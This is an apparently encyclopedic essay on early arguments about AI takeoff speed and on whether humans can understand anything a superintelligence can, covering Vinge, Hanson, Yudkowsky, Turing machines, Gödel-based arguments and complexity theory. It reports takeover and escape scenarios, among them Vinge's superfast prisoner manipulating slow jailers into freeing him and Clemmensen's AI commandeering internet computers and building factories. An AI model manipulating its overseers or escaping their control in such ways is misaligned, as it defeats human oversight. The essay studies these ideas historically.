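# Early arguments about AI takeoff speed and whether human and machine minds are universal computers

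## The two questions and where they were first argued

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and science-fiction writers have argued over how long it would take, with guesses from hours to a century or more. Many of them also argued over a question from the theory of computation, whether human and machine minds are universal computers that can run any program given enough time and memory. A person with a rulebook and enough paper can carry out, very slowly, any program that a computer can run. So perhaps human and machine minds differ only in speed and memory, and we could eventually do or follow anything that a mind far above ours could do.

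A hard takeoff is too fast for people to respond to as it happens, and a soft takeoff is slow enough that they can. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, while quality superintelligence thinks better than a human at any speed. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round. If this process speeds up, it is an intelligence explosion.

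Computational universality is the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Universality of understanding is the stronger and much more contentious claim that a mind could understand anything any mind can, given enough time and notes. Someone can accept that a clerk with a rulebook could execute every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still deny that the clerk would understand it.

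### Why people argued them together

Vernor Vinge linked the two questions in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. By "singularity" he meant the creation of minds greater than human, after which the old ways of forecasting would fail. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and whatever lies beyond that "strong superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and he clearly thought that a thousand years of dog life would not add up to any human insight.

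If a superintelligence is to people as people are to dogs, extra time will not help us understand it. But using this analogy partly assumes the conclusion, since humans may have crossed a threshold that dogs never reached, such as language or the ability to follow arbitrary written rules. In that case, a superintelligence might be faster than any of us but still understandable to us.

A difference in speed alone could still be enough for people to lose control. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, so that a year of his thought takes about 32 seconds on the outside. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of his own time the prisoner would find "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Vinge also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that ratio three weeks outside is more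 than 57,000 years inside. So even if minds differ only in speed, takeoff may not be soft. Whether they differ only in speed does affect what people could do during a soft takeoff, because they need some grasp of events to respond to them. In a 2008 interview reproduced in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared our position to that of a goldfish watching the conversation, then allowed that things might look different if the transition took years.

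The dependence also runs the other way, since a forecast that considers only speed omits part of what might drive a takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded a research institute on AI risk, had written a popular illustration of runaway progress in which AIs speed up the design of their own hardware. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said that the scenario was never plausible, partly because it ignored "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed".

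The economist Robin Hanson preferred to separate the two. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson could accept "qualitatively less understandable", which left timing as the central issue.

### From Turing to the blogs

Alan Turing started both lines of thought. In 1936 he introduced the idea of computational universality by describing a single machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it. In a 1951 lecture he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to outstrip us.

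John von Neumann's contribution is known secondhand, from a 1958 memorial article in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, but thought von Neumann was imagining ordinary technical progress without superhuman minds. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, modeled runaway progress in AI.

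According to Hanson in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Vinge had been speaking about the singularity since the 1980s, and the 1993 essay was his first article to collect those thoughts. In it, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

From the mid-1990s, much of the argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In September 1998 its members spent two weeks on Vinge's idea in a discussion organised by Hanson, and in 2002 they argued about whether a human could understand everything a superintelligence can. Late in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which they and colleagues later collected as a book. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral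 Codex Ten, describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change in 2018 and added new ones. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Four combinations of answers

AI takeoff may be fast or slow, and humans may or may not share the machines' universality of understanding. These two questions allow four combinations of answers, though not all of them had a committed defender.

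- Fast takeoff, understanding not shared. Dan Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, expected a collaboration of software and one or more people to become slightly more inventive than the cleverest human and then rewrite its own software. Within a few hours at most it would be making the best possible use of every computer on the internet. Some weeks later, at the outside, it would have its own factories, and the end product would be completely beyond our present comprehension. Vinge belongs here too, with reservations. In his replies to the commentators of 1998, Vinge admitted that he had no killer argument for the unknowability of superhuman minds, only an intuition. He had even warmed to a tamer picture, in which the self-aware part of such a mind is no deeper than a person's and sits on top of enormously better unconscious machinery.

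- Fast takeoff, understanding shared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, supplied an argument that fits. Suppose that engineers learn to build with atomic precision. They could then copy human brains into software (uploading) and run the copies on very fast computers; he cited a design for one the size of a sugar cube with a million times a human's processing power. Nothing here requires a mind better than a human one, so a person who thinks that minds differ only in speed can accept every step. Bostrom did not say that he thought so himself. He wanted an argument that avoided the problem of writing superintelligent software.

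- Slow takeoff, understanding shared. Hanson is the obvious holder. Vinge reported his view as being that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if perhaps slowly. That falls short of full universality of understanding (a general grasp is less than the whole), but it leans firmly that way. Hanson also doubted that faster processors by themselves would bring explosive growth.

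- Slow takeoff, understanding not shared. Nobody in the early exchanges stands squarely here. The programmer Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, comes nearest. He remarked that people from a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do incomprehensible, and that this "comprehension horizon" would keep shrinking as progress sped up. His gap lies between eras, though, and the people on either side of it have the same kind of brain. It is weak evidence that any kind of mind is closed to us.

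### "Spike", "swell" and "takeoff"

The distinction between abrupt and gradual change predates the terms for it. In *Re: Stopping the Singularity* (1996), Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Stockholm, described a scenario exercise in which one story depended on a single powerful event and four others unfolded more or less smoothly.

By May 1998 the two sides had nicknames. In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) called his own view the "spike", in which one person, or at most a few, would start a transition that would take days or weeks and leave a single superintelligence. Sandberg's view was the "swell", in which a large part of the research community, or society as a whole, would drive the change over perhaps a decade and leave many superintelligences.

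Clemmensen traced the disagreement to intelligence amplification, the use of computers to strengthen human thinking. The spike requires one technique so powerful that the people and machines using it quickly find the next. On the swell view, every such technique leaves hard problems unsolved, and each still requires a laboratory full of specialists. People who invent a better way of working with computers publish it, and a networking group picks it up; the inventors do not go on to revolutionise networking themselves. Sandberg (1998), answering under the same title, agreed and framed the difference as whether amplification raises general intelligence or mainly particular skills. He asked how easily an amplified researcher who hits a hardware problem could learn the whole of nanotechnology to get round it. It might be quicker to call in people who already know the field.

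The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" date back to at least September 1998, and somebody may well have used them earlier. Vinge used both in his replies to the commentators, which he finished before the open discussion began on 6 September. The spelling was not yet settled, and "take-off" appears beside "takeoff". He described a soft takeoff as a slow transition and called it "ever so much safer". He illustrated a hard takeoff with two states racing to build superintelligence, each sure that the winner would win for good. The race narrowed to a few final hours in which both took very big risks. He also applied the label "soft-takeoff" to the roboticist Hans Moravec's ideas, and he seems to have expected his readers to know what it meant.

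Others on the list used similar terms that month. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time".

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), in which Vinge listed three possible futures: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He thought many mechanisms could lead to each. For AI he saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive. The change would probably be gentle if humanity and its machines merged into one large organism, an idea he took from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*.

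He then ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a "very hard takeoff", driven by large numbers of small networked devices, first, and no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity, second. In his earlier replies he had expressed that worry about complexity as a mock law, which he did not claim was true: the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on. If something like that held, each tenfold gain in hardware would improve software by the same modest amount, and the takeoff might never start.

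Vinge (2005) gave a duration for a "hard" takeoff, which none of these messages did. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said it might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, while a soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. Bostrom later used three categories, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book on the subject, lists as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

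The schemes divide transition times differently. A three-week transition is a spike for Clemmensen, neither hard nor soft by Vinge's figures, and between fast and moderate for Bostrom. A five-year transition is soft for Vinge but moderate for Bostrom. Two authors who disagree about a "fast" takeoff may therefore expect much the same thing, so it helps to check what duration each has in mind.

Even so, the vocabulary had caught on. The collected 2008 debate has a chapter by Carl Shulman called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". The blog post *Better word than "singularity"*, from 2005 or later, proposed replacing "singularity" with "the Takeoff" because people who studied the subject already spoke of hard takeoffs.

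### What emails and blog posts are worth as evidence

Mailing lists are good records of what people thought and when. Clemmensen posted his account of the spike and the swell on the morning of 9 May 1998 and asked Sandberg to correct it. Sandberg replied about eight hours later that it was a good summary. Journals seldom provide a statement like this, in which Clemmensen described the slow view he opposed and Sandberg, who held it, approved the description. The list also records Yudkowsky's retreat from his hardware illustration, because Hanson had quoted it there and Yudkowsky had to say how much of it he would defend.

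None of this was peer reviewed, and the writers knew it. Vinge warned that his conjectures, taken together, were not consistent. He also complained that discussions of his singularity usually spread to things quite different from what he had written about. "Superhuman" could mean a fast upload in one message and something like a god in the next, so an apparent refutation often addresses a different claim. An early date on a message shows that somebody held a view early but doesn't support the view itself.

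The archives are also incomplete. In January 2002 Clemmensen mentioned that his 1996 paper was lost. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and reposted it the same day. Without him, an explicit forecast of a takeoff within hours might have been lost. Clemmensen added that he had changed his mind about part of the paper soon after writing it, which the paper itself doesn't show. Because of losses like this, we can say only that the term "hard takeoff" was coined in or before September 1998.

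## What theorems about computation say of human and machine minds

The claim that a clerk with a rulebook could run any program grew out of Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, usually by following someone else's instructions. Turing broke that work into its simplest steps and imagined a device, now called a Turing machine, that could do them.

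The machine has a tape of squares, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes on the square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

### Adding one by hand

Take a machine that adds one to a binary number, where 1011 means eleven. It has two states, "carrying" and "finished". It starts on the right-hand digit in the carrying state and follows three rules:

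- If it is carrying and scans a 1, it writes 0, moves left and keeps carrying.
- If it is carrying and scans a 0, it writes 1 and finishes.
- If it is carrying and scans a blank, it writes 1 and finishes.

Given 1011, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, moving left after each, then changes the next 0 to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The rule for blanks handles numbers like 111, where the carry moves past the leftmost digit and the answer needs an extra digit.

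This machine can only add one, but Turing's universal machine can imitate it, or any other machine, from a description written on the tape. In Turing's code, D followed by one or more As stands for a state. A lone D is a blank, DC is 0 and DCC is 1. If "carrying" is DA, the rule for scanning a 1 becomes DADCCDCLDA, which means that when the machine is in state DA and scans DCC, it writes DC, moves left (L) and stays in state DA. The description of the whole adding machine takes 33 characters, including the semicolons between rules.

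The universal machine keeps a record of the other machine's tape, position and state. To imitate one step, it compares the current state and symbol (here DADCC) with the beginning of each rule until it finds a match. It then writes out a new record with that rule's changes made, and starts again. Its own rules always stay the same. To get a different job done, we put a different description on the tape, and that description is what we now call a program. (Turing's own examples started from a blank tape and printed digits forever. Machines that take an input and stop are a later convention.)

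Turing also proved in the same paper that no machine can always tell, from a description of a machine, whether the machine described will go on printing digits forever. Extra speed and memory don't remove this limit, so a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would face it too.

### What logicians have proved and what they haven't

An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper and without insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, independently reached an equivalent claim using a very different approach.

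Some claims related to the Church-Turing thesis have been proved. The universal Turing machine can imitate every Turing machine. Church's definition of calculable functions picks out exactly the same functions as Turing's, and so do several very different later definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023), every serious attempt at a definition has picked out the same functions.

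Such agreement is good evidence, but it isn't proof, since all the definitions could share a mistake. In the 1920s, someone might have thought that a class called the primitive recursive functions contained every calculable function, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside it. Nobody has found a calculable function outside Turing's class in about 90 years.

Turing also argued from what clerks are like. A clerk can tell apart only so many symbols and can take in only so many at a glance. To check the number in "Theorem 157767733443477" against another number, he would have to go digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil. Turing assumed that a clerk needs only finitely many states of mind. If we grant all this, it follows mathematically that a Turing machine can do the clerk's work. To prove the thesis itself, someone would have to prove that this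 description of the clerk is right. Turing thought that "propaganda" suited such a claim better than proof. Several logicians have since replaced his description with formal axioms and derived versions of the thesis from them, but we then have to accept the axioms without proof.

This gap matters less for the argument about people and superintelligences, because showing that a person can run any program requires only the converse of the thesis. The converse is easy to prove, since a Turing machine's program is already a list of exact instructions that a person can follow without insight. The logician Elliott Mendelson called this proof as clear as any he had seen in mathematics. The unproved part is whether a person following rules could ever compute something that no Turing machine can.

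### How long it would take

Turing supposed that his clerk might do one step at a sitting, leave a note explaining how to continue, and forget the work. Someone else could then continue from the note, so a long calculation could pass through thousands of people without any of them knowing what it was for.

The work would also be very slow. A clerk who did one step every second, without sleeping, would need roughly 32 million years to imitate one second of a process that takes 10^15 steps a second, a round number within the wide range of estimates for the human brain. If eight billion people could divide the steps perfectly, they would still need about 35 hours, and most programs can't be divided nearly that well.

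Even one step a second overstates the clerk's speed. If the process has 10^15 symbols in its memory and we write 3,000 on each sheet of paper, the stack would be about 33,000 kilometres high, and the clerk would spend nearly all of his time fetching pages. Vinge's prisoner thought a million times faster than his jailers. The clerk's disadvantage is a billion times greater than theirs, so he could not work out anything about a fast-moving superintelligence in time for it to be useful.

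Paper is essential here because a machine with a fixed memory is not universal in the strict sense. A machine with 10 bits of memory can be in at most 2^10, or 1,024, different states. It cannot read a row of opening brackets of any length once and then check that the same number of closing brackets follows. If the row is long enough, the machine has to use the same state for two different totals, so it loses count. A laptop has much more memory but fails in the same way on a much longer row, as does an unaided brain if its memory is finite.

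External storage removes this limit for as long as the supply lasts. Turing allowed the clerk only finitely many states of mind but let the paper grow, noting that the clerk can always avoid a more complicated state of mind by writing more down. A person with a growing pile of notebooks and a laptop with a growing pile of disks are therefore universal in the same practical sense, since both can carry out computations that need far more memory than they have internally.

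### Is the mind itself a program?

A person's ability to run any program doesn't imply that the person's mind is a program, because a mind with powers beyond any computer's could also follow a program's instructions. Conversely, a dog's mind might be a program even though no dog could follow such instructions. If human minds do something that no program can, then an AI built from programs might never match humans in every respect, and the takeoff debate would rest on a false premise.

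The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can do things no computer can, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. It rests on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that, for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic, it is possible to write a statement in the system that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". The system cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

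Suppose a program produces all the mathematics that a mathematician can prove. Gödel's theorem applies to the program, so it cannot prove its own Gödel statement. But Lucas argued that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. She can therefore do something the program can't, so she is not that program. The same reasoning applies to any other program.

Most logicians reject the argument, usually because they dispute that the mathematician "can see" that the statement is true. She knows it is true only if she knows that the program is consistent. The program can itself prove that *if* it is consistent, the statement holds, so she has no advantage over it here. A program that could imitate a mathematician would be too long for anyone to be sure it was consistent just by reading it. She might also be a program without knowing which one, and then she couldn't write down the statement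 that the program supposedly can't prove.

Human beings also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that theorems of this sort limit only machines that never make mistakes, a standard we don't apply to mathematicians. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so we should consider what they accept after reflection. But they would still have to know that those beliefs are consistent. The shortest reply, from C. H. Whiteley in 1962, was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." The rest of us can see that it is true, and Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, but we wouldn't conclude that our minds are of a higher kind than his.

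Gödel objected to Turing's account of the clerk, arguing that a mind constantly develops as it is used, so the number of its states might grow without limit. But a program that learns also changes as it runs, and if it can keep adding storage, its number of states isn't fixed either.

The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2022) wrote *Will AI Succeed?* as the "yes" side of a planned debate book. He observes that no argument against computable minds is as widely accepted as Turing's limit on machines is among logicians. He concludes only that we know of no logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail, which does not prove that the mind is a program.

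A more positive argument comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A brain looks like a finite physical system. If Deutsch was right, a computer could reproduce everything that a brain does, including whatever Lucas's mathematician does when she "sees" that a statement is true. (Deutsch later drew much larger conclusions about what people can understand.)

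People often mistakenly credit this principle to Turing or think he proved it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists prominent philosophers who made this mistake, including Daniel Dennett. Turing's thesis is about what a person can do by rote, while Deutsch's is about what the laws of nature allow. Logic alone can't settle Deutsch's thesis, because only physics could rule out a machine that does its first step in one second, its next in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on. Such a machine would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds and could answer questions that no Turing machine can.

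Turing's student Robin Gandy narrowed the gap in 1980 by proving that a Turing machine can simulate any device that works in discrete, predictable steps and meets a few further conditions, even if a huge number of its parts work at once. We still don't know whether brains meet Gandy's conditions, or whether Deutsch's principle can be established another way. Penrose suspects that brains don't meet them, because of undiscovered physics that is uncomputable. Nobody has demonstrated an uncomputable process in a brain or anywhere else, so Deutsch's principle seems more likely to be true, but it remains unproven.

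### The same answers at very different costs

Even if human and machine minds can compute exactly the same things, one may be much better at it than the other. Suppose that a computer adds two 20-digit numbers by counting up from one of them. It may need around 10^20 steps, which at 10^15 steps a second takes about 28 hours. A child who adds column by column can finish in a minute or two, despite taking each step a million billion times more slowly, because the child's method is better. Universal computers can therefore differ in method as well as speed, so a machine could think better than we do as well as faster.

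Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Depending on the method, this growth can be slow or extremely fast. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips. With 20 there are about 6 × 10^16, and a machine that checked 10^15 trips a second would need about a minute to check them all. With 30 cities it would need about 140 million years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle 22 cities in a minute instead of 20.

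Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case of this problem exactly in a practical time, though nobody has proved it. The same is true of many problems in planning, design and reasoning.

### Does complexity theory rule out a runaway?

Some critics of a hard takeoff think this kind of growth prevents one, because each improvement to an AI would be harder to find than the last, and so even a much smarter AI would make little progress. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made this argument in two blog posts, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* and a more mathematical sequel. He used the example of computational chemistry, where molecules are still hard to model even though computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s.

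His argument is easiest to judge with a numerical example. In this example, a team with an AI research ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2, the work needed to build an AI rises with the square of its ability, and every generation has the same amount of time. The first AI can do twice as much work as the team did, so its successor has an ability of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next reaches about 3.4 and the one after that about 3.7. The values approach 4 but never exceed it. Naam reported that ability levels off in this way in nearly every model where difficulty rises faster than ability.

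A well-known reply is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. In it, Gwern points out that the levelling-off depends on giving each generation a fixed amount of computation. Take away the deadline in the example and the result changes. Going from ability 1 to 2 takes one unit of time. Going from 2 to 4 takes four times the work at twice the ability, so it takes two units, and going from 4 to 8 takes four. Ability now rises in a straight line and never levels off. If the AI can also obtain more hardware, it may go faster. (Naam said that his models left out the general improvement of hardware over time.)

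Linear growth isn't an explosion, so Naam is right that there is no runaway on these assumptions. But he hasn't shown that AI would stay near the human level. Even in the version that levels off, the final AI is four times as able as the whole team that began the process. As Gwern says, I. J. Good and Vinge needed improvement to continue only until AI was well above the human level.

Naam's first post contained a more pessimistic calculation, in which an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent.

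A broader form of the argument is that most of the problems an intelligent agent must solve are intractable, so no AI could do much better at them than we do. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that people who work on computationally hard mathematics need not fear for their jobs. He also mentioned that computers already play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Those games are hard in the same sense, so their hardness has not kept computers from surpassing us.

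The theorems that rule out solving certain problems mostly concern finding exact answers, in the worst case, by a method that works for every input. In practice we can usually relax at least one of those demands. Programs have found the shortest trip through as many as 85,900 cities, and for a tour of 1,904,711 cities they have come within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Naam also cited protein folding, some cases of which are exponentially hard. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins to near-experimental accuracy without solving the general problem.

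The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that these limits probably apply to brains as much as to computers. To defeat us, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

Small advantages also add up when a contest is repeated. On the ratings that Gwern gives for 2016, the best chess program should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at his peak. Its chance of winning a five-game match rises to about 99.8%. That calculation ignores draws by treating the expected score as a chance of winning, but the principle is sound.

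These replies refute the claim that complexity theory forbids powerful AI. They don't show that a hard takeoff will happen, since an AI could take decades to become far more capable than people. The outcome in Naam's model depends on how steeply the difficulty of AI research rises, which can't be derived from complexity theory. Its theorems apply to precisely defined problems, such as finding a route through a list of cities. Building a mind twice as intelligent isn't a precisely defined problem, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence. The best way to estimate how steeply the difficulty rises is to look at how much research past improvements in AI have required.

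## The 2002 dispute over whether a human could understand everything a superintelligence can

People often argue that we could not understand a superintelligence because it would be to us as we are to insects. Finney (1998), in *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, asked what insects get wrong about us. He wrote that an insect probably understands nothing at all, so it is odd to complain that it fails to understand people. But evolution has given it a working model of its surroundings, which lets a butterfly, for example, find flowers, avoid predators and tell when it needs food. The fair test is how well such a model predicts people, in the model's own terms.

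Finney thought that insects pass this test fairly well. A butterfly treats a person as one more large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around us without understanding what we are doing. We might likewise predict a few simple things about a superintelligence without understanding most of its thinking. Finney suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be predictions of this sort.

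A simple model may leave out whatever matters most. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts covered large parts of the American West. By the early 1900s the species had died out, probably because farmers had ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Avoiding large animals did not protect the locusts from ploughing. Finney listed only insects that survived us, so his list may make our own prospects look better than they are. Still, he had replaced a vague question about understanding with a more answerable one about what a mind can predict and in how much detail.

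### Corbin's claim

The list's main argument about understanding began on 4 October 2002, when a member named Lee Corbin proposed that most adults can understand anything, given enough time. Corbin (2002), in *Universality of Human Intelligence*, called such beings "universally intelligent" and thought that most people reach this level at about 14 to 16. By then they can work out the consequences of what they have thought so far and condense the result into a sentence, which they can use in their next thought. Deutsch has taken a similar position, and so has the novelist Greg Egan, if a commenter on *greg egan and the incomprehensible* paraphrases him correctly.

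At first, Corbin's only requirement was time. After someone pointed out that his thinker would need to write things down, he added unlimited pencils and paper later that day. He also excluded anything that no finite intelligence could work out, such as the problems Turing proved no machine can solve. The boldest version of his claim was that no alien and no superintelligence is smarter than a human being "except for time and speed", provided the human never falls ill, runs out of money or dies.

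Corbin compared his claim that no idea is beyond human understanding to the Church-Turing thesis, which has no known counterexample, and he expected the search for such an idea to fail too. The comparison makes his claim look stronger than it was, because he had no definition of understanding as precise as logicians' definitions of computation. The lack of a counterexample was also weak evidence, since nobody in 2002 had access to an alien or a superintelligence whose theories a person could try and fail to learn.

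Eugen Leitl, another member, raised the first objection within an hour and a half. He wrote that a dog's mind running for a billion years would not invent quantum physics, and neither would a monkey's. But if people have crossed a threshold that animals haven't, as Corbin thought most teenagers had, then these examples, like Vinge's dog, don't show that a superintelligence could understand things people can't.

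Leitl also said that human brains have barely changed in about 50,000 years and that most of the progress since then has happened outside people's heads. He meant that there is nothing special about present-day people. Yet the point helps Corbin at least as much. If a brain that evolved among stone tools can learn quantum physics once it has teachers and notation, then it could always do far more than anyone had seen it do. (How much more is another matter, and the history of one species can't tell us.)

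### The man in the Chinese Room

Yudkowsky replied that Corbin had to distinguish running a program from understanding what it does. A simple processor with unlimited memory can simulate a mind that understands something, but the processor itself understands nothing.

He was drawing on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe a native speaker is writing them, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, so a computer that ran the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either.

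A common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the room. He does the job of a processor, and if anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Yudkowsky rejected Searle's conclusion about machines but agreed that the man does not understand Chinese. He wrote that someone could simulate a Chinese speaker's uploaded brain by hand without ever noticing that the symbols stood for neurons.

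Later the same day Yudkowsky argued that a mind must contain an explicit representation of a pattern to understand it. If the representation exists only in the "gazillions of bits of paper" and has no interesting effect on the man's brain, he said, the man is just standing in for a processor.

Corbin accepted nearly all of this and wrote that the whole system understands Chinese, but the human who moves the paper around does not. He therefore gave up the simplest argument for his own claim, that people can understand anything because they can run any program. He now had to show that a person with enough time could do more than follow the rules.

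### The shortest-program argument

Yudkowsky had also attempted a proof. Every pattern has a shortest program that produces it. If that program is too large to fit in a human brain, a person with enough paper could still run it but, in Yudkowsky's view, could never understand the system as a whole.

Patterns like this certainly exist. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has one more than 20 bits shorter. However large a brain is, most patterns longer than its memory won't fit in it, even when compressed.

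Yudkowsky's proof applies to every finite mind, and Sandberg took it to show something about "finite beings" in general. Suppose, for illustration, that a human brain can hold 10^15 bits and a superintelligence 10^18. A pattern whose shortest program has 10^17 bits fits in the superintelligence's memory but not the human's, while one that needs 10^19 bits fits in neither. The superintelligence has the same kind of limit as we do, but a higher one. Someone who believes that minds differ only in speed and memory can therefore accept the whole proof, because the difference it establishes is in memory.

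People might also be able to close a gap in memory. Rafal Smigrodzki agreed with Yudkowsky about present-day brains but thought that Corbin might still be right. He argued that humans, unlike dogs, can deliberately improve their own minds, and that given time they could rebuild themselves until they understood anything such a process could reach. He admitted that this might not count as human understanding, just as our thoughts don't belong to *Homo habilis*. He replied that our descendants would be carrying on a human wish to understand, whereas no ape set out to become us. Even if he was right, this doesn't support Corbin's central claim, which was about a sixteen-year-old with the brain she already has.

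A worse problem with the proof is that it equates understanding something with having an exact description of it. The air in an ordinary room contains roughly 10^27 molecules. A full list of their positions and speeds would not fit in any brain, and no short program would produce it. Yet a school pupil can understand why a sealed can may burst when it gets hot, using only temperature, pressure and volume. Much of her understanding consists of knowing that she can ignore nearly all the detail about individual molecules.

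There is nothing to understand in a series of coin flips. A superintelligence that memorised a trillion of them would have a longer list than a human could memorise, but no more insight. The proof therefore works best for the least important patterns, such as coin flips.

The argument can be repaired by counting a pattern's regularities but not its accidental details. Mathematicians have proved that some strings have regularities that take nearly as much space to describe as the string itself, so a regularity too large for a human brain is possible in principle. These proofs don't establish whether a superintelligence would ever care about such a regularity. Yudkowsky moved towards this version of the argument in the second round.

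### Sandberg's rabbit

In the clearest definition of understanding in the thread, Sandberg said that to understand a thing is to have a representation that predicts, at some suitable level of detail, what it will do and how it will interact with other things. A rabbit understands carrots well enough to dig them up and eat them. A farmer can also grow them, and a biologist knows something of their chemistry, genetics and evolution. By this definition, Finney's butterfly, which predicts people's behavior only as that of large animals, would understand us a little.

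On this definition, we have to specify which aspects of things must be understood, and in how much detail, before we can ask whether a human could understand everything. No mind, however intelligent, could predict a chaotic system in full detail for long. In other areas, a human may do nearly as well as a superintelligence because finer detail isn't useful. Sandberg noted that mathematics captures a great deal of physics and seems to suit human brains well, especially with the help of pen and paper.

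Sandberg observed that some kinds of understanding have a deadline, which is a problem for Corbin's argument. A footballer who works out the right pass ten minutes after the whistle hasn't understood the game in the way players need to, and the same is true of a guest who thinks of a witty reply the next morning. Corbin treated unlimited time as a harmless idealisation, but the time limit is what makes such subjects hard. A person trying to keep up with a fast takeoff would face the same difficulty.

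Sandberg suspected that minds could differ in what they understand without one being smarter. Much understanding comes from translating one subject into another. For example, Descartes turned geometry into algebra, so that a circle became the equation (x − a)² + (y − b)² = c², and many hard problems about shapes became easy problems about numbers. If two beings made sense of the world through different sets of translations, and neither could follow any route between the two sets, they would have different kinds of understanding.

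Corbin doubted that this could happen. Kepler found ellipses in a mass of planetary data, and Corbin was sure that any rival theory of the same data would turn out to have the same structure. He expected that match to be much easier to see than either theory had been to discover. But some matches are hard to establish. Mathematicians suspected from the 1950s that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a matching modular form, and they didn't finish proving it until 2001. Because they did eventually prove it, the possibility Sandberg raised still has no example.

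### The mathematician who worked for a trillion years

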